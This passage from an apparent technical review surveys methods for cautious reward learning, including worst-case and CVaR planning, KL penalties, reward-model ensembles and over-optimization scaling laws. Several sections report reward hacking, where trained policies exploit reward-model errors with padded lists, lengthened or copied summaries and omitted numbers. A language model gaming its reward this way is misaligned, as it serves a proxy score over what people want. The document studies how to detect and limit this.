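The robot can take the worst case over a whole path or separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses one square of gravel and one of sand. One possible reward function gives −1 for gravel and 0 for sand, and another does the reverse. The worst case is −1 over the whole path but −2 step by step, which is lower than the path's total under either reward function. The step-by-step version was still much more reliable in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because they had only a limited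 number of sampled rewards. The whole-path version needs a single sample that assigns low reward to every kind of dangerous ground.

They also point out that a robot this cautious avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method can fail if no weighted sum of the chosen features comes close to the true reward. Their model treats Alice's mistakes as random, and they left experiments with real designers to future work.

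### Worst-case scores need a reference point

Taking the worst case across several reward functions has a less obvious problem. Suppose the feedback leaves two possible reward functions for actions A and B. Adding the same constant to every reward in one of them changes no preference, but it can change which action has the better worst case:

| Scoring | Action | Function 1 | Function 2 | Worst case |
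|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| | B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With 1 added to function 2 | A | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| | B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Relative to A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | B | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With the original numbers, A has the better worst case. Adding 1 to function 2 gives B the better worst case, even though A still scores 0.4 higher than B under function 2. The decision therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

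If A is the baseline policy, the designer can subtract A's reward from both actions under each function. Any added constant then cancels, so the last two rows are the same for both versions. Robust baseline regret uses a similar comparison when the environment is uncertain.

The choice of reference still affects which action is chosen. Measured relative to B, action A scores −0.2 under function 1 and +0.4 under function 2. Its worst case is therefore −0.2, so B is chosen with a score of 0. Worst-case scoring favours the reference action because that action always scores 0. This is reasonable if the reference is a policy people already trust.

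Average scores do not have this problem. If the two functions are equally likely, A's average is 0.1 higher than B's both before and after the change.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same problem in their appendix. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect their formula for inferring weights, because Z(w) cancels it, but it does affect their worst-case planning. They tried three reference points: the robot's starting position, the average features from the training map, and the other paths available. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

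### Max-min policies from expert guidance

Inverse reward design needs a probability for every possible reward. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use only a set of possible rewards, which they derive from an expert's policy. A reward function belongs to the set if the expert's return under it is within ε of the best possible return. The agent then looks for the policy that solves

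max over π of min over w of ( w · f(π) )

where w runs over the weights in the set and f(π) contains the total of each feature that the agent can expect under π, with later steps discounted.

The set can contain infinitely many reward functions, so the agent cannot check them one by one. It can test a single candidate by using ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for that reward. If this policy beats the expert by more than ε, the candidate is not in the set, and the comparison also rules out many similar candidates. Huang and colleagues prove that the ellipsoid method can use such tests to find the exact solution in polynomial time. The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so they also propose a simpler algorithm based on follow-the-perturbed-leader.

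The simpler algorithm treats the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent who chooses the reward. In each round:

1. The agent adds up all the weights the opponent has chosen so far, adds random noise, and finds the best policy for the total.
2. The opponent adds up the features of the agent's past policies, adds random noise, and picks the reward in the set that gives this total the lowest score.

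After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random. With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the worst-case return of this mixture is below the best possible by no more than

k² · (6 + 4√(ln(1/ξ))) / √T

where k is the number of features. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. With five features and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only after about 12 million rounds, and each round includes a full reinforcement learning problem.

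In one experiment, the agent was given an expert policy for a 10 by 10 grid with four kinds of terrain, then had to cross a 50 by 50 grid that also had a fifth kind. The max-min policy completely avoided the unfamiliar terrain and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. An agent that gave the fifth terrain a random reward often crossed it.

Learning from a second expert can make an agent less cautious. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Huang and colleagues added a blue block on the left and a yellow block on the right. The first expert had seen only the blue block and kept away from it, and an agent that learned from this expert alone avoided both blocks. The second expert had seen only the yellow block and was willing to pass it. An agent that learned from both experts moved over a wider range, extending further to the right.

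The method uses absolute returns, so adding a constant to one possible reward can change the policy it chooses. Huang and colleagues give an example with two routes and ε = 25. The expert takes the top route, which returns 100 under one possible reward and 70 under the other. The bottom route returns 90 under both, so the max-min policy takes it instead. Adding 30 to both routes' returns under the second reward would fit the expert's choice just as well. But the top route would then return 100 under either reward, while the bottom route's worst return would still be 90, so the agent would stay on the top route. If the agent instead measured each route's return relative to the expert's, it would stay on the top route with or without the added 30.

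### Sampling rewards from preferences

A max-min policy gives an extremely unlikely reward function as much influence as a likely one if both are in the set. The alternative is to give each function a probability, but this used to take far too long for complex tasks because earlier methods solved a new reinforcement learning problem for every reward function they considered. An Atari game required more than 10 hours of training per function.

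*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, which learns from preferences between recorded game trajectories. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a preference depends only on the total rewards of the two trajectories, so the computer can calculate it without playing the game again.

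The method first trains a neural network to summarise each game screen in 64 numbers. The network learns to make useful summaries by ranking the demonstrations and doing several other tasks, such as predicting the next screen. It then stays fixed, and the reward for a screen is a weighted sum of its 64 numbers. The computer adds up each of the 64 numbers across the screens in a trajectory once and stores the totals.

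It then draws many sets of weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a small random change to the weights. In its simplest form, the procedure accepts every change that makes the weights more probable, and accepts any other change with a probability equal to the new weights' probability divided by the old weights' probability. Over time, it visits each set of weights roughly in proportion to how probable that set is given the evidence. With 66 preferences, one for each pair of 12 demonstrations, the method produced 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop.

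Each sampled reward then gives any policy a return, and the average of these returns is the policy's expected return. The 5% value at risk is the return that the policy reaches or exceeds under 95% of the samples. With 200,000 samples, it is roughly the 10,000th lowest return. It works as a lower confidence bound, but the 95% probability covers only uncertainty about the weights and depends on the Bradley-Terry model being correct.

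### The policy that did nothing

Brown and colleagues tested these bounds on Atari games using an agent saved at four stages of training on the real game score, and a policy that did nothing. In Breakout, where the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, the do-nothing policy never released the ball. They also tested a Breakout policy trained to maximise the most probable of the sampled rewards.

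| Game | Policy | Mean return | 5% value at risk | Real game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Earliest saved agent | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
| Beam Rider | Latest saved agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Earliest saved agent | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | Latest saved agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
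| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing had the highest mean return, although its real score was 0. The saved agents with higher scores also played for longer, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the sampled rewards included a small bonus for every step. Doing nothing let the game continue until it timed out after 99,994 steps. Its mean return was about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for the latest saved agent, but it lasted over 30 times as many steps. The length also made its return more uncertain, since a reward of −0.016 per step is enough to bring the total below −1,500. The lower bound therefore ranked doing nothing far below every saved agent.

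In Breakout, the bound wrongly ranked doing nothing slightly above the earliest saved agent and ranked the best policy last. The best demonstration had scored only 32 points, so none of the demonstrations showed what happens when the ball reaches the upper rows of bricks. The preferences could not rule out that hitting those bricks was bad. A cautious designer who relied on this bound would have rejected a policy that scored 401 and kept one that scored 41.

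Brown and colleagues corrected both mistakes by adding two trajectories, one from the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one from the policy that did nothing, ranked below them. The best policy's bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the do-nothing policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5. A low bound can therefore show where to ask the teacher for more feedback, as well as which policies to avoid.

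The bounds also ranked four human demonstrations of Beam Rider correctly. In one, the player moved and fired convincingly but tried not to hit any enemies. Its bound was 2.4, compared with 5.8 for a good demonstration and 4.5 for a poor but genuine attempt.

### Balancing the average against the worst cases

Value at risk does not measure how bad the worst 5% of cases are. Suppose a policy returns 1 under 95 of 100 equally likely rewards. Its 5% value at risk is 1 whether it returns 0 or −100 under the other five. Finding the policy with the highest value at risk is also NP-hard.

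Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, instead use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst cases. For the worst 5%, it would be 0 or −100 in this example. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ · (expected return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

The designer sets λ between 0, where only the worst cases matter, and 1, where only the average does. A car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road should use a low λ, while a robot vacuuming an unfamiliar carpet can use a higher one.

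The return in this formula can be the policy's own return or the difference between it and a baseline's. The two versions can lead to quite different decisions. In the earlier example with three actions, A is the baseline and the estimated rewards of A, B and C are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, BROIL with the worst 5% of cases would choose these policies:

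| λ | Using the policy's own return | Using the difference from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B 95%, C 5% | A 100% |
| 0.5 | B 92%, C 8% | B 89%, C 11% |
| 1 | C 100% | C 100% |

At the most cautious setting, the version that compares returns against A stays with A. B has only an 8% chance of being worse than A, but in the worst 5% of cases it is worse by 0.05 on average, which this version counts as a loss. The other version moves almost entirely to B because it uses only each action's own return, and B's is higher in bad cases, with a CVaR of about 0.50 compared with 0.40 for A. The small share for C shows that BROIL can use a poorly understood action in moderation, because C's errors are unlikely to coincide with B's.

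If the transition probabilities are known and the states and actions are discrete, BROIL is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions and to unknown transition probabilities.

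In one of their experiments, a factory could either replace a machine's parts or let the machine age. Replacing parts had a fairly predictable cost, while letting the machine age was cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest of four stages, and sometimes in the two stages before it. Accepting a slightly lower expected return made the worst cases much less severe.

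In another experiment, an agent watched a single demonstration on a grid of red and white squares. The demonstrator walked only on white, so the penalty for red was uncertain. At λ = 0, the version that used the policy's own return took a shortcut through a red square, because some of the sampled rewards penalized white squares nearly as much as red ones, which made a short path best. The version that used the difference from the demonstrator's return avoided red entirely, because the demonstrator had never incurred that penalty. As λ rose, this version became more likely to take the shortcut.

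Both versions did better than two earlier methods, one that considered only the worst case and one that ignored risk. However, the researchers scored all the methods on the rewards they had sampled from the demonstration, the same rewards that BROIL optimises for. The experiment shows that BROIL achieves its stated aim, but not that the sampled rewards resemble what a real demonstrator wants. Brown and colleagues say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

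### When the best-fitting reward fails

Unlike Bayesian methods, a pessimistic confidence set doesn't require a starting probability for each reward function. The set contains every reward function that fits the teacher's answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and the learner picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across the set.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study this approach for single-step decisions. They prove that a policy that maximises the best-fitting reward can fail, while a pessimistic policy improves at close to the best possible rate as data accumulates, if the data meet a coverage condition.

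The best-fitting reward can mislead, as in this invented example. A teacher compares action B with a baseline 1,000 times and prefers B 600 times. The teacher also compares each of 100 other actions with the baseline, but only three times each. These actions are all worse than the baseline, and each has a 40% chance of being preferred in any one comparison. A given action therefore has a 6.4% chance of winning all three of its comparisons, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 99.9%.

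The Bradley-Terry model fits best when an action that won every comparison has the highest reward the designer allows. An agent that maximises the best-fitting reward will therefore almost certainly choose a bad action. Another million comparisons between B and the baseline wouldn't help, because they give no information about the other actions.

The 95% lower bound on B's reward is 0.30 above the baseline's reward. For an action that won all three comparisons, the lower bound is 0.54 below the baseline's reward. The pessimistic agent therefore chooses B, and would do so no matter how many rarely compared actions there were.

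Pessimism succeeds here because there is plenty of data about B, a good action. If the best action had been rarely compared, the pessimistic agent would have missed it. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that a pessimistic method needs single-policy coverage, meaning it can compete with any policy that the data cover well. A method without pessimism needs all-policy coverage, because it can do worse than even a well-covered policy unless the data cover every policy it might choose.

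Zhu and colleagues' analysis applies only to linear reward models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Zhan and colleagues extended the analysis to more general reward models, according to *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024).

### Min-max training with new comparisons

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, uses a confidence set to train a language model over many rounds. In each round, the new policy solves

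max over π of min over r of ( J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r) )

where r runs over the reward functions in the confidence set and π_ref is the policy from the previous round. This is the comparison that robust baseline regret makes, with the uncertainty now in the reward. Added constants cancel, and if the true reward is in the set, an exact solution can't be worse than the policy it replaces.

Unlike the methods that rely on fixed data, this one also collects a new comparison in every round. It trains a separate policy whose responses differ from the current ones in ways that earlier comparisons barely cover. Feedback on which response is better then shrinks the confidence set where it was widest.

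Jia proves that the total shortfall from the best policy over K rounds grows roughly in proportion to κ · d · √K, where d is the number of features. No algorithm can do better than d · √K, so the result is close to optimal apart from κ. κ measures how little a comparison reveals when one response is much better than the other, because the teacher then gives the same answer almost every time. It is about 22 if rewards can differ by up to 3, and about 150 if they can differ by up to 5. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with κ², so κ can make the guarantee very weak.

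The proof assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. For neural networks, Jia replaces the strict confidence set with a penalty on reward functions that fit the comparisons poorly, and updates the policy and the reward model in turn. The guarantee does not cover this version. Jia reports that it outperformed existing methods on five benchmarks, but these measure accuracy on reasoning and knowledge questions, not whether each policy was at least as good as the last by human standards.

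### Pessimism when nobody knows where the data came from

Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Some pessimistic versions of it require the probability of each response under the process that generated it. These probabilities are often unavailable. For example, the responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, come from many language models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain.

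Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, does not need these probabilities. It divides the comparisons into several separate subsets and trains one policy on each. For every possible response, it takes the lowest probability that any of the policies gives, and then rescales the results so they add to 1. Suppose two policies give three responses these probabilities:

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lowest | Rescaled |
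|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Policy 1 strongly favours X, but policy 2 does not, so PEPO usually chooses Y.

A language model has too many possible responses to list in a table, so PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability the chosen policy gives it. In the example, PEPO accepts X from policy 1 one time in six and always accepts Y or Z. This takes two attempts on average, and more when the policies differ more.

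The table leaves out a correction for constants. Each policy's probabilities imply a reward for every response, but only up to a constant that can differ between prompts. Taking the lowest value without correcting for these constants could cause the same problem as adding 1 to one of the reward functions. To correct for them, PEPO measures each policy's implied rewards relative to their average over the responses to the same prompt in the other subsets.

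Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs only single-policy coverage. The proof applies when there are few enough prompts and responses to treat each one separately. In experiments with language models of 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters, PEPO consistently outperformed direct preference optimization. Splitting the data into more subsets produces more policies, which makes the lowest estimate more cautious but leaves less data for each policy. According to the theory, the best number of subsets is the smallest that guarantees pessimism.

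### Lower bounds when raters differ

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* derives lower bounds on reward that account for differences in raters' reliability. When these bounds are used to choose responses, the expected shortfall from the best choice falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The method can separate reliability from reward only if part of the formula for reliability is known in advance. The proof that the estimates converge also requires the algorithm to start close enough to the true values.

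These bounds are on each response's own reward, so the choice can depend on how the designer encodes the features. Suppose a single feature has an estimated weight of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5, and two responses have feature values of 1 and 2. Their 95% lower bounds are −0.32 and −0.65, so the system picks the first response. If the designer subtracts 3 from every feature value, the probability of every comparison stays the same, but the lower bounds become −2.65 and −1.32, and the system picks the second. A bound on the difference in reward between each response and a reference response would be the same under both encodings.

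## Limiting updates to language models trained on preferences, from 2019

Confidence sets and exact lower bounds are hard to compute for a large neural network. Developers of language models have mostly used a simpler limit, a penalty on distance from the reference policy, regardless of how much evidence supports the change. From 2023, researchers combined this penalty with estimates of the reward model's uncertainty.

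### The KL penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers read four possible responses to a text and picked the best. A reward model fitted to their choices supplied the reward r, and the language model then learned to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where y is a response and β sets the size of the penalty. (This β is unrelated to a teacher's rationality coefficient.) The divergence is the same as in trust region policy optimization, but with the new policy first, so the penalty is the average of β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the new policy's responses. If training raises a response's probability from 1% to 10%, the penalty takes β · log 10, or about 2.3β, off its reward. The researchers either fixed β or adjusted it during training to keep the divergence near a target. Without the penalty, they warn, the policy can move too far from the original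 language model. The objective itself is older: *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces it to work from 2017 that called it "conservative fine-tuning".

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form. For a single prompt, let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add to 1. Solving for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

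J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two policies agree, so the best policy is π*. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the starting belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies Z and the exponentials by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.

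In the example with three actions, the baseline always chooses A. If it were the reference policy, the probabilities of B and C would stay at 0 whatever their rewards, because the formula multiplies the reference probabilities. Suppose instead that the reference policy chooses each action a third of the time and β = 0.2. With estimated rewards of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, the exponentials are about 12, 20 and 55, and the new policy chooses A 14% of the time, B 23% and C 63%.

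A larger penalty moves the policy less. C gets 39% of the probability with β = 1 and 98% with β = 0.05. But C gets the highest probability at every β, because the formula doesn't include the standard deviations.

### Measuring over-optimization

A reward model is most reliable for responses like those it was trained on. As the policy is trained to get higher scores, it produces responses less like those, including some that the reward model scores too highly. Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

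To observe overoptimization, researchers need the true reward of many responses, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

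They optimised with reinforcement learning, in most experiments without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted best were

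best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value about 2.7 times as far out. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

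Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The gold model never contradicted itself, so inconsistent answers can't explain the decline. Nor can simple random error in the proxy. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, the share of an apparent gain that is real is

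variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the true reward and the error in the score have equal variances, half the gain in score is real. Choosing higher scores would then raise the true reward by less than the score, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other form. One candidate is heavy-tailed errors, in which very large overestimates are fairly common.

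They also tested the KL penalty and found that it did not change the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), already limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, though not how far many updates can move in total.

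*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model does not prevent over-optimization. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula. This version explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

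### When a program checks the answer

For some mathematics and programming tasks, a program can check the language model's answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong. There is then no reward model to exploit, and some developers drop the KL penalty. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) sets β to 0 to simplify the optimisation and cites three other works from 2025 that do the same.

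Other papers keep the penalty. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses it to prevent excessive drift and stabilise training when data are limited, and the basic objective in *SpeCal* (2026) also includes it. Even when a reward is based on a correct check, it may not cover everything people want. According to *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, language models trained only on whether the answer is right tend to overthink.

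### Scoring with several reward models

Where the reward does come from a fitted model, designers can use several reward models instead of one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of such an ensemble. Suppose four of five reward models give a response 1.0 and the fifth gives it 0:

| Rule | Formula | Score |
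|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the scores | 0.80 |
| Worst case | lowest score | 0 |
| Variance penalty | mean − λ · variance, here with λ = 0.5 | 0.72 |

The mean is not pessimistic, because one model that badly overrates a response can raise the average. The worst-case rule is a crude version of a confidence set that uses five reward functions instead of every function that fits the data.

The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a language model of 1.4 billion. The main proxies had 44 million parameters. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human labellers. The five members of each ensemble learned from identical data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples.

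With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy (the abstract gives 70%). Neither the worst-case rule nor the variance penalty led to over-optimization, even when the proxy chose among 12,500 responses. Mean scoring did lead to over-optimization when the labels were noisy.

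Over-optimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with β = 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, with β = 0.2, and the policy then ended up with a much lower gold score. The two limits therefore work well together, because the ensemble discourages responses the reward models disagree about and a smaller KL penalty is then enough.

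With noisy labels and mean scoring, the variance between the reward models rose during training to about 2.5 times its initial level, as the policy found responses that some of the models scored too highly. With the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%.

### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble reveals an error only if its members disagree about it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) examined how often they do. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a large body of text (pretraining), which is then trained on preferences (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

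On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when used for optimisation. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, which makes them less useful as checks on one another.

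In best-of-n sampling for the summaries, responses chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the reference policy 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining reached 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the reward models' errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they saw more over-optimization in reinforcement learning.

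They also had to deal with the arbitrary constants in the Bradley-Terry model, which can differ between reward models and make the lowest or middle score meaningless. To do this, they added a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two rewards in every pair towards zero.

Even the most varied ensembles failed to prevent five kinds of reward hacking:

- Answers from a helpful assistant turned into lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected responses alike, but after training about half of the answers were.
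- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- The same summaries copied about twice as much from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

All the reward models in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples in their data but underestimate it far away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

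The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the shared error. Suppose five reward models all overrate a response by 0.4, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance is 0.0025, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the score by about 0.001. The deduction would be the same if they all overrated the response by 4.

Ensembles also need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore looks for an uncertainty estimate that works with a single existing reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways to reduce these requirements, such as putting several small output layers on one shared network, or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. The shared network gives up some of the variety that made Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles better.

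### One formula for the three rules

Coste and colleagues chose their three scoring rules because similar rules had worked in other areas of machine learning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical preprint with no experiments, derives all three from a single formula.

They start with a probability distribution p over the possible rewards of a response. An imaginary opponent may replace p with a worse distribution q, but pays a KL penalty for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

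effective reward = min over q of ( E_q[r] + β · KL(q, p) )

The solution uses the same algebra as the KL-penalized objective. Let q* be the distribution proportional to p · exp(−r/β). For any q, the total in brackets equals

β · KL(q, q*) − β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The first term is 0 when q = q* and positive otherwise, so

effective reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average is over p.

If β is very large, the opponent can hardly change p, and the effective reward approaches the mean. If β is close to 0, the opponent can put all the probability on the lowest possible reward, which gives the worst-case rule. If p is a normal distribution, the formula becomes exactly

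mean − variance / (2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is an approximation. The response that four reward models score 1.0 and one scores 0 has a variance of 0.16, and its effective reward is:

| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

At β = 0.2, the opponent puts 97% of the probability on the one dissenting model. At β = 0.05, the approximation falls to −0.80, although no reward model scored the response below 0. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, since a single low score can dominate the exact formula. The approximation is also imprecise with so few models, because the estimated variance typically has a relative error of about 71% with five.

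They set the opponent's β equal to the β in the policy's own KL penalty, so designers would not have to tune λ. This is somewhat reasonable because a policy that can move further from the reference has more opportunity to exploit errors. But they acknowledge that the two numbers have different roles and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues' results suggest that the difference could be large. They successfully combined a KL penalty of β = 0.01 with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, whereas the formula would set λ to 50.

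### Applying the effective reward to the three actions

The standard deviations of A, B and C are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. With normal errors and β = 0.2, the effective rewards and resulting policies are as follows, again with a reference policy that chooses each action a third of the time:

| Action | Mean | Effective reward | Policy using the mean | Policy using the effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
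| A | 0.50 | 0.494 | 14% | 31% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.594 | 23% | 50% |
| C | 0.80 | 0.400 | 63% | 19% |

Uncertainty costs C half of its estimated reward and costs A and B almost nothing, so B becomes the favourite.

Uncertainty counts against C in this formula because of the choice to guard against an opponent. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, with the signs reversed, by treating the reward as unknown in the Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty and averaging over it. For normal errors, that version adds variance/(2β) to the mean and would give C 92% of the probability.

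A pessimistic score also does not ensure an improvement on the reference policy. By the original estimates, the reference policy has an expected reward of 0.633, while the pessimistic policy, which is based on effective rewards, has 0.608. If the errors are independent, the pessimistic policy has about a 67% chance of being worse than the reference, compared with about 25% for the policy that uses the mean. The reference policy chooses C a third of the time, and choosing C less often lowers the expected reward if C is as good as estimated. Neither the effective reward nor the version of BROIL that uses a policy's own return includes a comparison with the reference policy.

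### A smaller step does not make harm less likely

Suppose the baseline always chooses A, and the designer is considering moving some probability to B or C. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gain from moving probability s from A to B has a mean of 0.10s and a standard deviation of about 0.071s. If the probability moves to C instead, the mean is 0.30s and the standard deviation is about 0.403s.

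| Change | Expected gain | Loss in the worst 5% of cases | Chance of making things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% from A to B | 0.010 | at least 0.0016 | 8% |
| 1% from A to C | 0.003 | at least 0.0036 | 23% |
| 10% from A to C | 0.030 | at least 0.036 | 23% |
| 100% from A to C | 0.300 | at least 0.36 | 23% |

The chance of a loss depends on the mean divided by the standard deviation, and s cancels out of that ratio. So a smaller step from A to C reduces the possible loss but leaves the chance of a loss at 23%. To reduce that chance, the designer has to change the direction of the step or collect more evidence.

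The chance that moving from A to B makes things worse also depends on whether their errors are related. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would partly cancel in the comparison, and the chance would be only 2%.

### Limits weighted by reward variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, ask which direction of update is least likely to make the policy worse than the reference. They first trained ten reward models in the same way to see how much their scores varied. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of the score for the same response was typically about 4 to 5, which is a standard deviation of a little over 2. Much of this variance arose because each model added a different constant to its scores. The difference in score between a better and a worse response varied much less, with an average variance of 2.37 for chat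 and 0.09 for reasoning.

Their theory assumes that the estimated rewards equal the true rewards plus normal errors with a mean of zero. The errors may be larger for some responses than for others, and they may be correlated. For independent errors, the proposed limit on an update is

Σ σ²(y) · (π(y) − π_ref(y))² ≤ ε

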